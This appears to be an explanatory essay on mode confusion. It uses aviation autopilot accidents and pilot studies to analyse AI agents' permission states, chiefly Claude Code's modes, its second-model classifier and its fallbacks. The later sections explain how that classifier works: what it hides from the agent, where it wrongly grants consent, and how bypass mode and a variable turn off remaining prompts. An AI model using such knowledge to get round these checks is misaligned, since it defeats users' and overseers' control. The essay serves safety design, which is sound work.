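# Mode confusion and AI agents active in settings they were not designed for

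## Modes, mode errors and the settings a system was designed for

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it interprets inputs and what it does on its own. With caps lock, for example, the same key types a small letter in one mode and a capital in the other. Autopilots and chemical plants also have modes, and so do AI agents, which now carry out long tasks on people's code, files and databases. A person can act on a mistaken belief about which mode is active, or a mode can be active in a setting its designers never planned for. Researchers in aviation and process control have studied both problems for decades.

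### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter, flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, began its final descent at the prescribed point but at about four times the proper rate. It hit a wooded mountainside 58 seconds later, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died.

A320 pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees (flight path angle mode) or as a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). Both modes used the same knob and the same small window, and pilots switched between them with a push-button some distance away. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the display left off the last two zeros. One click of the knob changed the setting by a tenth of a degree in one mode and by 100 feet per minute in the other, so 33 clicks from zero gave either value.

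The two commands produce very different descent rates. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so an aircraft with a ground speed of *s* knots on a path of angle *a* descends at 101.3 × *s* × tan *a* feet per minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so at 140 knots, an ordinary speed for a final approach, the descent rate is roughly 820 feet per minute, close to the 800 that the French investigators used as their reference. The error is then about 2,500 feet per minute. The aircraft was flying faster, at 180 to 192 knots, and in still air a 3.3-degree path at those speeds needs 1,050 to 1,120 feet per minute. On that path it would have lost about 1,100 feet in the 58 seconds, but it lost about 2,400, descending from 5,000 feet to the mountainside at about 2,600.

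The usual account is that the captain dialled an angle while the autopilot was expecting a rate. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) is more guarded. From the flight data the investigators concluded that vertical speed mode was "almost certainly" active. No recorder could tell them what the pilots believed. So they drew up a tree of possible causes, struck out the branches that the evidence excluded, and kept three explanations:

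- The crew thought flight path angle mode was active, having forgotten to switch or having pressed a look-alike button nearby. The Commission called this "quite probable".
- The crew knew that vertical speed mode was active, but the captain mechanically dialled the "33" he had worked out in his briefing a few minutes before. This too was "quite probable".
- The equipment failed, either because the mode button did not work or because the autopilot received a different value from the one in the window. This was "not very probable".

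The Commission of Investigation's chapter on causes, *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), adds that the Commission could not establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty". The US Federal Aviation Administration's later summary, *Airbus A320-111*, is less cautious. It agrees that the mode mix-up remains unproven but says the investigators called it "highly probable".

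The best evidence for a mix-up is that the captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees and the aircraft then settled at 3,300 feet per minute, a figure that a careless turn of the knob is unlikely to have produced. The error was also common in training. The Commission of Investigation estimated that cases which went unnoticed for some time occurred about once in 100,000 flying hours, against once in a million for the known fault that corrupted the dialled value. It warned that reporting channels undercount such events. But a captain who misjudged the mode and one who dialled a remembered number would have left the same traces, including the matching digits, so the mode error at Strasbourg is best treated as a serious possibility.

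It is easier to establish what the crew failed to notice. The vertical speed indicator must have shown amber for about the last 40 seconds. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes because the speed was rising, but apparently did not ask why it was rising. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and both were new to the aircraft, with about 160 and 60 hours on it. The letters that identified the mode were a third the size of the digits beside them. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The Commission could not show that the panel's layout had caused the error, but thought it made such errors more likely. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993), France's civil aviation authority had alerted airlines to the risk of confusing the two modes within a month of the crash. A later version of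 the display shows the rate in full, as "-3300".

### Mode errors and mode awareness

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. The idea comes from psychological research on everyday slips. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) sorted roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, by where the path from intention to action had gone wrong. In most slips, people fail to carry out what they intended, for example by reaching for the wrong jar or lapsing into an old habit halfway through. In a mode error, the person forms a sensible intention and carries it out correctly, but has misjudged the situation. Norman took the name from text editors that had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then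 the means of undoing the damage. Norman already listed aircraft autopilots among the devices at risk.

Norman's category of mode errors is wider than the one used here. It also includes a man who reached up to take off glasses he was not wearing, and another who picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in". Both men misread the situation, but no device was in the wrong mode. For AI agents, it is useful to distinguish misjudging the mode from misjudging the setting because the remedies differ.

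Sarter and Woods (1993), who tested airline pilots in a simulator, argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that mode errors are a different problem when a device can run long sequences by itself. A person who loses track of the mode in a text editor does no harm until she types, but a pilot who loses track of an autopilot's mode can also do harm by failing to step in. She therefore needs mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active, what it does and what will change it. A pilot who cannot predict the next mode change does not know when to look at the display that will show it.

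An indirect mode change happens without any command to change mode. Sarter and Woods describe one that contributed to a crash. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had entered, the autopilot began to capture that altitude. The pilot entered a lower altitude during the capture, which also switched the autopilot to a mode called "open descent". Sarter and Woods infer that he did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to expect the switch. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle and no time to recover.

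*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) describes a machine's status as a vector, which lists the active mode of each component. Each component has its own set of modes, and only one in each set is active at a time. At Strasbourg the list included a heading mode for direction, vertical speed mode for descent and a speed mode for the engines. The A320 paired the direction and descent modes, so heading went with vertical speed, and track with flight path angle. The Commission thought the captain might have stayed in heading mode to make the controller's turns easier to follow. If so, that choice also meant the autopilot would treat the next number entered for descent as a vertical speed.

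Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that designers build machines with many modes largely for economy. Software lets a designer put the functions of many devices into one screen and a few keys, and sell the result in many markets. The keys then have to mean different things at different times. The panel looks simple, but its user has to deal with complexity that comes from settings she may never work in.

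### AI agents, harnesses and permission states

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. The harness also enforces permissions. The permission state sets which actions run without approval, which need a person's approval and which are blocked. It is a mode in the full sense, because the same typed request to delete old customer records can produce a written plan, a request for approval or an empty table depending on the permission state, just as the captain's "33" could be an angle or a rate.

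### Three ways to go wrong

Five symbols are enough to keep the different failures apart.

- *M* is the mode that is active.
- *B* is the mode the person believes is active.
- *E* is the actual setting: this road, this plant, this database.
- *Ê* is the setting the system "believes" it is in, which means whatever its own data or reasoning represent. In a car that may be a sensor reading; in an agent, a configuration value or a line in the model's working notes.
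- *D(M)* is the set of settings for which the designers built mode *M*, also known as its operating conditions. In automated driving the term is operational design domain.

**Mode confusion** occurs when the user's belief about the mode differs from the actual mode (*B ≠ M*). Suppose a developer believes her agent can only read files and propose changes, but the day before she had switched it to a mode in which it makes edits without asking. She asks how one might rename a function, and the agent renames it in forty files. The project is a scratch copy, which this mode is meant for, and the agent's notes correctly describe it as one, so the only error is her belief about the mode.

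**Context-inappropriate activation** occurs when *E* is outside *D(M)*. Suppose a harness has a run-everything state designed for disposable test machines, and an engineer in a hurry turns it on for a session on the company's live database. He knows which state he chose, and the agent has correctly identified the database as live, so a better display of the mode would not help him. The first bad command will still affect real customers.

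In a **misread setting** (*Ê ≠ E*), the agent is wrong about where it is. For example, an agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and proposes to delete every row. Its permission state holds each deletion for approval, and the designers built that state for live systems as well as copies. The user knows that the state is on, so the mode is suitable and she has judged it correctly. The damage depends on whether she reads the request before she approves it.

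Each failure can occur alone, so fixing one does not fix the others, though in practice they often occur together. If the misread setting had also allowed the agent to run everything without asking, while the person believed it would ask first, all three conditions would hold and nothing would prevent the agent's mistake from affecting the data.

If the Strasbourg crew forgot to switch modes, *B ≠ M*. The same is true if the button was faulty, even though the pilots did everything correctly, because mode confusion is a mismatch and need not be anyone's mistake. If the captain correctly identified the mode but dialled a wrong value from memory, *B* equals *M*, and the error lies outside the frame because there was no mode confusion. A badly worded instruction can cause the equivalent error in an AI agent.

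A sound arrangement can also fail over time. An indirect mode change alters *M* but not *B*. A change in the world can move *E* outside *D(M)* while the mode stays on, as when a driver-assistance function built for dry roads keeps operating in snow. *Ê* can also become outdated or be lost. For example, many harnesses save space by context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of an agent's conversation with a summary, and the summary may omit the line recording that a database is live.

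The frame has no symbol for the person's belief about the setting. An engineer who picks the run-everything state because he mistakes the live system for the test system still knows which mode he is in. The frame represents his mistake as *E* outside *D(M)*, just as it represents the hurried engineer's deliberate choice. But the mistaken engineer needs better information, whereas the hurried one needs something to stop him.

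An interlock, a device or rule that blocks an action unless measured conditions are met, can stop both. It works whatever anyone believes about the mode, but its reliability depends on how well it measures *E*. A bypass deliberately suspends an interlock or a permission check, sometimes for good reasons such as maintenance, and removes that protection. A safe default determines what the system does when it has no instruction, no verdict or no reliable knowledge of its setting, so that *Ê* is blank.

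## How pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing

Pilots command some mode changes with a button, as on Air Inter 148, but a modern autopilot also makes many indirect mode changes, which pilots often miss.

### How an autopilot changes mode

On an airliner, the autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. The flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route, can direct both from take-off to landing. Pilots who need a quick change can leave the stored plan and dial in a single heading, speed, altitude or vertical speed on the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons below the windscreen.

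Sarter and Woods, who studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, describe mode changes that happen when the pilot commands them or when the aircraft reaches a target or a protection limit. Suppose a pilot dials in 10,000 feet, asks for 2,000 feet per minute and presses the vertical speed button. The mode changes because she commanded it. Near 10,000 feet, the autopilot reaches its target and switches by itself to a mode that holds the altitude. If a controller then clears her to 12,000 feet, she has to dial in the new altitude and choose a climb mode again.

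A protection limit can change the autopilot's mode if the pilot sets a steeper climb than the engines can sustain. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the climb rate, and the autothrottle controls the speed. Once the engines reach maximum thrust, the speed starts to fall. Before it falls too far, the system switches to level change mode without any action by the pilot. This mode uses the nose to hold the speed and lets the climb rate vary, so the aircraft no longer holds the rate she set.

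The flight mode annunciator shows all this in a row of abbreviations on each pilot's main flight display, with separate places for the modes that govern direction, height and thrust. In a typical layout, reproduced in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), active modes appear in green. Below them, in white, are armed modes, which will take over when some condition is met. On Boeing aircraft, a green box surrounds a new mode for a few seconds. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots still miss 30 to 40% of mode changes. A typical airliner has about 25 modes. Pilots also select a mode in one place and read the result in another. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation of Boeing's research, lists this separation among the reasons for poor monitoring.

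### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after its autothrottle stopped controlling the speed and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway, and 3 of the 307 people aboard died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with 33.5 hours on it under instruction. The instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role, and a relief first officer watched from behind. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally marks the descent path was out of service.

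*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reconstructs the approach from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report. The crew let the aircraft drift above the proper path, and it was 450 feet too high when it crossed the final approach fix, 5.4 nautical miles from the runway. At about that point the pilot flying dialled in 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. Shortly afterwards he wanted to descend faster and selected flight level change, the 777's equivalent of level change mode. Because the selected altitude was above the aircraft, the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward and the autopilot raised the nose to climb to it. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. The autothrottle responded to the override by entering HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot has put them.

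| Stage | Action of the pilot flying | Autothrottle mode | What controlled the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nautical miles out, at 4,300 feet | Selected a descent of 1,000 feet per minute | Speed | The autothrottle, with thrust |
| After the final approach fix | Selected flight level change | Thrust | The autopilot, with the nose |
| Moments later | Switched off the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | HOLD | Only the pilot |

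Asiana's pilots had to judge at 500 feet whether an approach was stable. The aircraft had just slowed to the correct 137 knots and was only slightly above the correct path, though it was about to become too slow and too low. Its engines were turning at 24% of their rated speed, but a stable approach needed about 56%. It was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. As the aircraft dropped below the path, the pilot raised the nose, which slowed it further. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at about 90 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

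Until those last few hundred feet, the aircraft's behaviour gave the crew little sign that the autothrottle was in HOLD. While the speed was above 137 knots, a working autothrottle would also have kept the engines at or near idle. HOLD and the ordinary speed mode therefore looked much the same to the pilots, apart from the word on the display.

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk in which two of the investigators explained why nobody read that word. The display had drawn attention to the change for ten seconds. The instructor was busy with the flaps when the pilot flying selected flight level change, and the pilot flying did not call out the selection, although the airline's procedures required it. When the speed fell too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the pilot flying at least 24. William Bramble, one of the investigators, attributed the delay largely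 to expectation. People look less often at a quantity they think a machine is controlling, especially when busy with a manual task.

A more conspicuous display might not have been enough for the pilot flying. He told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would return to the selected speed after he had moved the levers by hand. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to this faulty mental model. He was wrong about which mode was active, which is mode confusion in the strict sense, but even if he had read "HOLD", he could still have expected the autothrottle to protect him. He also believed it would activate by itself if the aircraft became too slow. The autothrottle had this feature, but it did not work in HOLD. An Asiana ground instructor said he had warned a class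 that included this pilot about the exception.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which draws guidance bars on the display. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit, which served another purpose, of switching both off and then turning one back on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides on the accident, records that this crew went through the switches one after the other and never had both off at once, so the autothrottle did not go back to holding the speed.

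The investigators primarily blamed the crew's handling and monitoring, and listed the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it in HOLD. According to the public broadcaster KQED, US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The pilots' association AOPA reported that Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB, said the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "it wasn't designed to do", though he added that training might have misled him. Everyone agrees that the aircraft did not behave as the pilot expected, but they disagree about who should have prevented that mismatch.

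### What pilots know

Research from two decades earlier suggests that such gaps were common. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Two-thirds of the pilots with at least 1,200 hours in the aircraft disagreed, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

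Pilots also described mode changes that nobody had commanded in 28 reports, most often the protective switch from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 reports concerned how the computer plans a descent. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction but left the original cruising altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. When they were due to descend, the aircraft stayed level. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why, and once they had started the descent, the computer used 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. Only 15% of the pilots replied to the survey, and those with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so it is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how often they occur.

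Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. Trouble with basics, such as entering data in the right format, largely disappeared after the first three training sessions. In later sessions the crews still had trouble with uncommanded mode changes and with how modes affected one another. Some could correctly describe what the autothrottle did on a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an abandoned one.

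To test this more directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. The scenario included problems drawn from the earlier reports, and the researchers asked the pilots questions during quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks.

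Unusual situations produced very different results. The researchers asked how the pilots would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so she has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Only five could name both of the main messages the mode display would show during the take-off run. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.

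The take-off answers measure knowledge more than behaviour, because the pilots only described what they would do. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. The experienced pilots showed no marked advantage on this question. Experience helped much more with simple forgetfulness. Five of the six newcomers at least once entered a new target and then failed to engage the mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Some participants, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge until the scenario exposed them.

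The mistake in the take-off question is the reverse of the one at San Francisco. Most of the simulator pilots overlooked that the autothrottle would become active again after they pulled the levers to idle. The Asiana pilot did the same and expected the autothrottle to resume, but it did not. A general rule such as "manual input overrides the autothrottle" or "the autothrottle resumes on its own" will therefore fail in some modes.

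### What pilots look at

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded pilots' eye movements in a study published in 2007, because questions about knowledge cannot show whether a pilot saw the display. According to Mumaw's account of the design, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all flying only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Air traffic control changed their runway, altitudes and speeds, which repeatedly forced the aircraft out of its planned modes. At three points the experimenters also put a false mode on the display to see whether anyone would notice.

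The pilots looked at basic quantities such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. In one test, the experimenters left the aircraft in a version of its vertical navigation mode that holds the present altitude and will not start the planned descent. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that the aircraft was in the right mode. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the wrong mode on the display and done nothing about it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised and did not understand why.

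So more than half of the failures happened after the pilot had looked. A brighter annunciator could have helped the remaining seven, but the nine needed something else. Some of them may have looked at the letters without noticing them because they were thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman cite the well-known experiment in which almost half of the viewers, busy following the action in a video, failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Other pilots among the nine may have read the letters correctly without knowing what that version of the mode would do. The experimenters could not tell these explanations apart from eye movements alone, so they also tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight.

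A pilot can also know the mode without reading the label. Björklund and colleagues (2006), who also tracked pilots' eyes, found that crews relied little on the mode display and used various other strategies to follow the autopilot. A pilot may remember which mode she selected, hear a colleague announce it or infer it from what the aircraft does. Inferring the mode this way is efficient as long as different modes make the aircraft fly in visibly different ways. At San Francisco, the difference was not visible until the speed was already at its lower limit.

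Pilots can infer a mode change too late, as a 1995 simulator experiment cited in Rosenkrans's 2008 article shows. The researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

Much less evidence exists about crews. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017), which recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews, notes that most earlier research had studied individual pilots in the flying role and very little had examined the pilot whose job is to monitor. This gap matters because a second pilot is the standard protection against the problems described so far, and at San Francisco there was a third pilot as well.

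### Surprises on ordinary flights

Experimenters fill an hour with difficulties that an airline pilot may not meet in a year. To find out what happens in normal service, de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?" Pilots had such a surprise about three times a year on average, or roughly once in 110 flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one caused damage. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and on duty periods of over eight hours.

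These results suggest that the consequences are usually not serious, but a survey of surprises counts only the cases that somebody noticed. A pilot who misjudges the mode is never surprised if the assumed mode and the actual one would have done the same thing on that flight. The simulator experiments expose many of these cases, which is one reason their failure rates are so much higher.

### Whether "loss of awareness" explains an accident

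Investigators often write that a crew "lost awareness" of the mode or the situation. Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004 that such a phrase relabels an accident without explaining it. When a crew did not know something that turned out to matter, the investigator calls this a loss of awareness and then reports the loss as the cause. With hindsight, almost any accident fits this description, so no evidence could count against it.

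Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is a respectable scientific concept because researchers can measure it separately from performance. A pilot may complete a flight safely despite poor awareness, or fly badly despite good awareness. To measure awareness, an experimenter can, for example, blank the screens during a simulated flight and ask the pilot for the current speed. This works even when nothing has gone wrong, and the result can contradict a prediction.

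The 747-400 experiment supports this reply because the breakdown occurred at different points in different pilots, and those points call for different remedies. The objection still applies to any account that offers only a label. Bramble's explanation of Asiana 214 offers more, because it connects a false belief about the autothrottle to where the pilots looked and how long they missed the falling speed. Without those steps, "inadequate monitoring" would mean little more than that the aircraft became too slow.

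*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), co-written by Dekker, uses the Dutch survey to compare two theories. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people trust automation too much, so they become complacent and pay too little attention. Rankin, Woltjer and Field argue that people are trying to make sense of a complex system and are surprised when events stop fitting their understanding of it. According to the paper, if overtrust were the problem, a surprise should sharply reduce trust, and warnings or colleagues should often reveal the mistake. In the survey, however, 59% of the pilots reported no change in trust, and 89% had discovered the surprise themselves.

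The paper concludes that the sense-making theory fits better, and the data on trust favour it. The evidence about causes is weaker. Pilots could name several causes for their last surprise. The paper reports lack of knowledge at 19% and too much trust at 12%, but the 12% is a share of all 315 causes named. Pilots named too much trust in 21% of the 180 surprises. If the 19% is also a share of surprises, as the wording suggests, the two causes were about equally common. The most common answer by far was a system malfunction, at 63%. The paper interprets this as lack of understanding, since aircraft systems rarely fail, but the survey did not establish whether the equipment had worked. Pilots are also not well placed to report their own complacency.

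### Making a mode change harder to miss

A pilot has to look straight at the mode display to read it, and during a busy approach her eyes are usually elsewhere. Two studies tested signals that pilots can notice without looking directly at them. Sklar and Sarter (1999) used vibration against the skin to announce unexpected mode changes in a simulator, and Nikolic and Sarter (2001) used lights at the edge of the visual field. Pilots detected more changes, and detected them faster, with either signal than with the usual visual indications. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks.

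These cues address the failure to notice. They would have helped less with the nine 747-400 pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it, unless those pilots looked without taking it in. Sarter (2008), in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, names poor feedback as only one of the main sources of mode errors, along with inadequate mental models and the complexity of systems whose parts affect one another.

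Regulators have mostly asked for better feedback. In its autopilot guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1329B, which Rosenkrans quotes in his 2008 article, the Federal Aviation Administration recommends that the display draw extra attention to an armed mode when it becomes active, such as by boxing or flashing the new label for about ten seconds. It also recommends a clear and distinct indication for sustained speed protection. In some cases where the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can correct, the agency recommends a sound so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects. Some specialists call this "bark before bite". In the accompanying 2006 rule, the agency asks manufacturers to consider known traps, including a single switch that sets different kinds of target.

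The Asiana crew also had ten seconds of highlighting. An alternative is to warn the crew about the consequence, whatever the mode. In 2003 a joint US government and industry safety team recommended that autoflight systems tolerate errors or at least alert the crew when the chosen mode conflicts with the aircraft's speed and height. Asiana's 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruising flight, where a crew has height to spare and time for the engines to respond. It sounded at 120 knots, when the aircraft was already far down the approach. After the accident the NTSB called for an alert that accounts for speed, altitude and engine response time together.

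Better training can improve pilots' mental models, but pilots also learn a great deal informally. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their understanding of the autoflight system until they had flown it in service for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from that experience. But ordinary flights seldom include an abandoned take-off or an overridden autothrottle, so pilots have few chances to correct a false belief about either.

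Designers can also give pilots less to learn. Boeing researchers have presented a design for a future autoflight system with only seven modes, from taxiing to landing, labeled by what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN".

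## How permission states work in present AI agents

Users can misjudge an agent's permission state because several settings apply to each action at once and the state can change during a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the main example here because Anthropic documents its permission states and the transitions between them in detail.

### Claude Code's six modes

Developers type requests to Claude Code in ordinary language, in a terminal or a code editor, and one of Anthropic's Claude models works on them.

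Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that separates the modes well. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. The fate of that command depends on the mode:

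| Mode | What runs without asking | The command to delete shared branches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second AI model approves | The second model reviews it and should block it |
| Auto | Everything the second model does not block | The second model reviews it and should block it |
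| Don't ask | Reading in the project folder, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass | Almost everything | It runs |

The middle column follows Anthropic's current guide to the modes and an earlier edition, *Choose a permission mode*. The last column shows how those rules apply to a user who has auto mode available and has written no rules of her own.

Some mode names are misleading. "Accept edits" also approves commands that delete files and folders inside the project folder. "Don't ask" is one of the strictest modes, despite its permissive-sounding name, because it refuses every action that would otherwise require asking the user. A user who thought it worked like bypass mode would know which mode was active but be wrong about what it did, like the Asiana pilot who thought the autothrottle was "always working".

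Bypass mode has a few exceptions. For example, Claude Code still prompts the user for approval before running a command that it recognises as one that would delete the user's home directory. Since version 2.1.311, a user can switch off that prompt too by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

Anthropic intends bypass mode only for isolated machines where the agent can do no damage that matters. The harness only partly checks these operating conditions. On Linux and macOS, it will not start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox, an enclosure in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. A developer can still use the mode under an ordinary account on her everyday laptop. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start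 in bypass mode. The figure does not separate isolated machines from ordinary ones, but it makes context-inappropriate activation a practical concern.

### One command through auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies decides the outcome.

The harness first checks for a matching rule. Users and administrators can write rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for particular commands. A deny rule that matched the branch deletion would stop it at once, and an "ask" rule would trigger a prompt. An allow rule would normally let a matching command run. However, auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that approves every shell command or every Python program. Such a rule would let the agent run almost anything without review.

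The suspended rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so Manual mode can be less restrictive than auto mode. Suppose a developer has a rule that approves every shell command. She grows nervous about the clean-up and switches from auto to Manual to check each step. Manual mode has no second model, and according to Anthropic's description of the order of checks, calls go on to the allow rules. Her rule matches, so the deletion runs without a prompt, although auto mode would probably have blocked it. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule of this kind. Another 43% had rules that approved whole programming languages, which the company considers almost equivalent.

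In Degani, Kirlik and Shafto's terms, Claude Code's status includes at least the permission mode, the rules and the sandbox, but the mode label shows only the permission mode.

If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, the harness itself approves read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, with exceptions for a few protected files, including the agent's own settings. A deletion on a shared server is neither a read nor a local edit, so the harness sends it to the second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

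As Anthropic first described the classifier, it works in two stages. A quick first pass outputs only whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time with reasoning. The second pass allows most of the harmless actions that the first one stopped, but it also lets through a few additional dangerous ones.

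The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. These removals also hide most of the evidence about the setting. If an agent's query shows that a database holds live customer data, the classifier does not receive the result. It has to base its decision on the command, what the user wrote and any list of trusted systems that an administrator has supplied.

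Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, the harness itself first checks whether the project contains any and gives the classifier the result. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the review, so Claude Code doesn't send separate requests for it.

By default the classifier blocks changes to production systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It should also block the branch deletion, since the request was vague and the deletion is hard to undo. Consent is harder to determine. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated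 this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and can look for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry. She can also give permission in the conversation, but she has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it does not name the branch to overwrite. Her approval normally covers one action.

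### What changes the state

Like the 737's autopilot, Claude Code changes its permission state on command and when it reaches a limit. An administrator can also change the state remotely, and Anthropic can change the starting state in a new version.

| Event | Result | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses Shift+Tab | The next mode in the cycle | Direct |
| The user approves a plan | Auto mode, or Manual review of each edit, as she chooses | Direct, but tied to another decision |
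| The user approves a command with "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Auto mode | Direct, but tied to another decision |
| The classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | Auto mode pauses and prompts return | Indirect |
| The user approves an action after such a pause | Auto mode resumes | Indirect |
| An administrator turns auto mode off | A running session leaves auto mode | Indirect |
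| Auto mode is unavailable when a session starts | The session starts in Manual mode | Indirect |
| A new version changes the built-in default | New sessions start in a different mode | Indirect |

Pressing Shift+Tab repeatedly in auto mode switches to Manual, then accept edits, then plan, then back to auto, with no confirmation on entering auto. If the user made bypass mode available at launch, it comes between plan and auto. While a plan is waiting for approval, Shift+Tab approves it.

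A user who approves a plan also chooses the mode for carrying it out. One option normally reads "Yes, and use auto mode". If auto mode is unavailable, the same option accepts edits automatically instead. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, it switches to bypass for the rest of the session. The option is clearly worded each time, but a user who picks it from habit can grant very different permissions in different sessions.

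The fallback after repeated blocks resembles the 737's protective switch to level change. Any action that goes ahead resets the count of three, but the count of 20 runs for the whole session until it triggers a fallback itself. Users cannot change either number. The fallback adds prompts, so a user who does not expect it mostly loses time. The return to auto mode is riskier, because a user who sees prompts reappear may reasonably expect to see every command, but approving the first one returns review to the classifier.

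Some sessions run from a script, with nobody present to approve actions. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached either limit. Anthropic now lets the run continue, but the action remains blocked.

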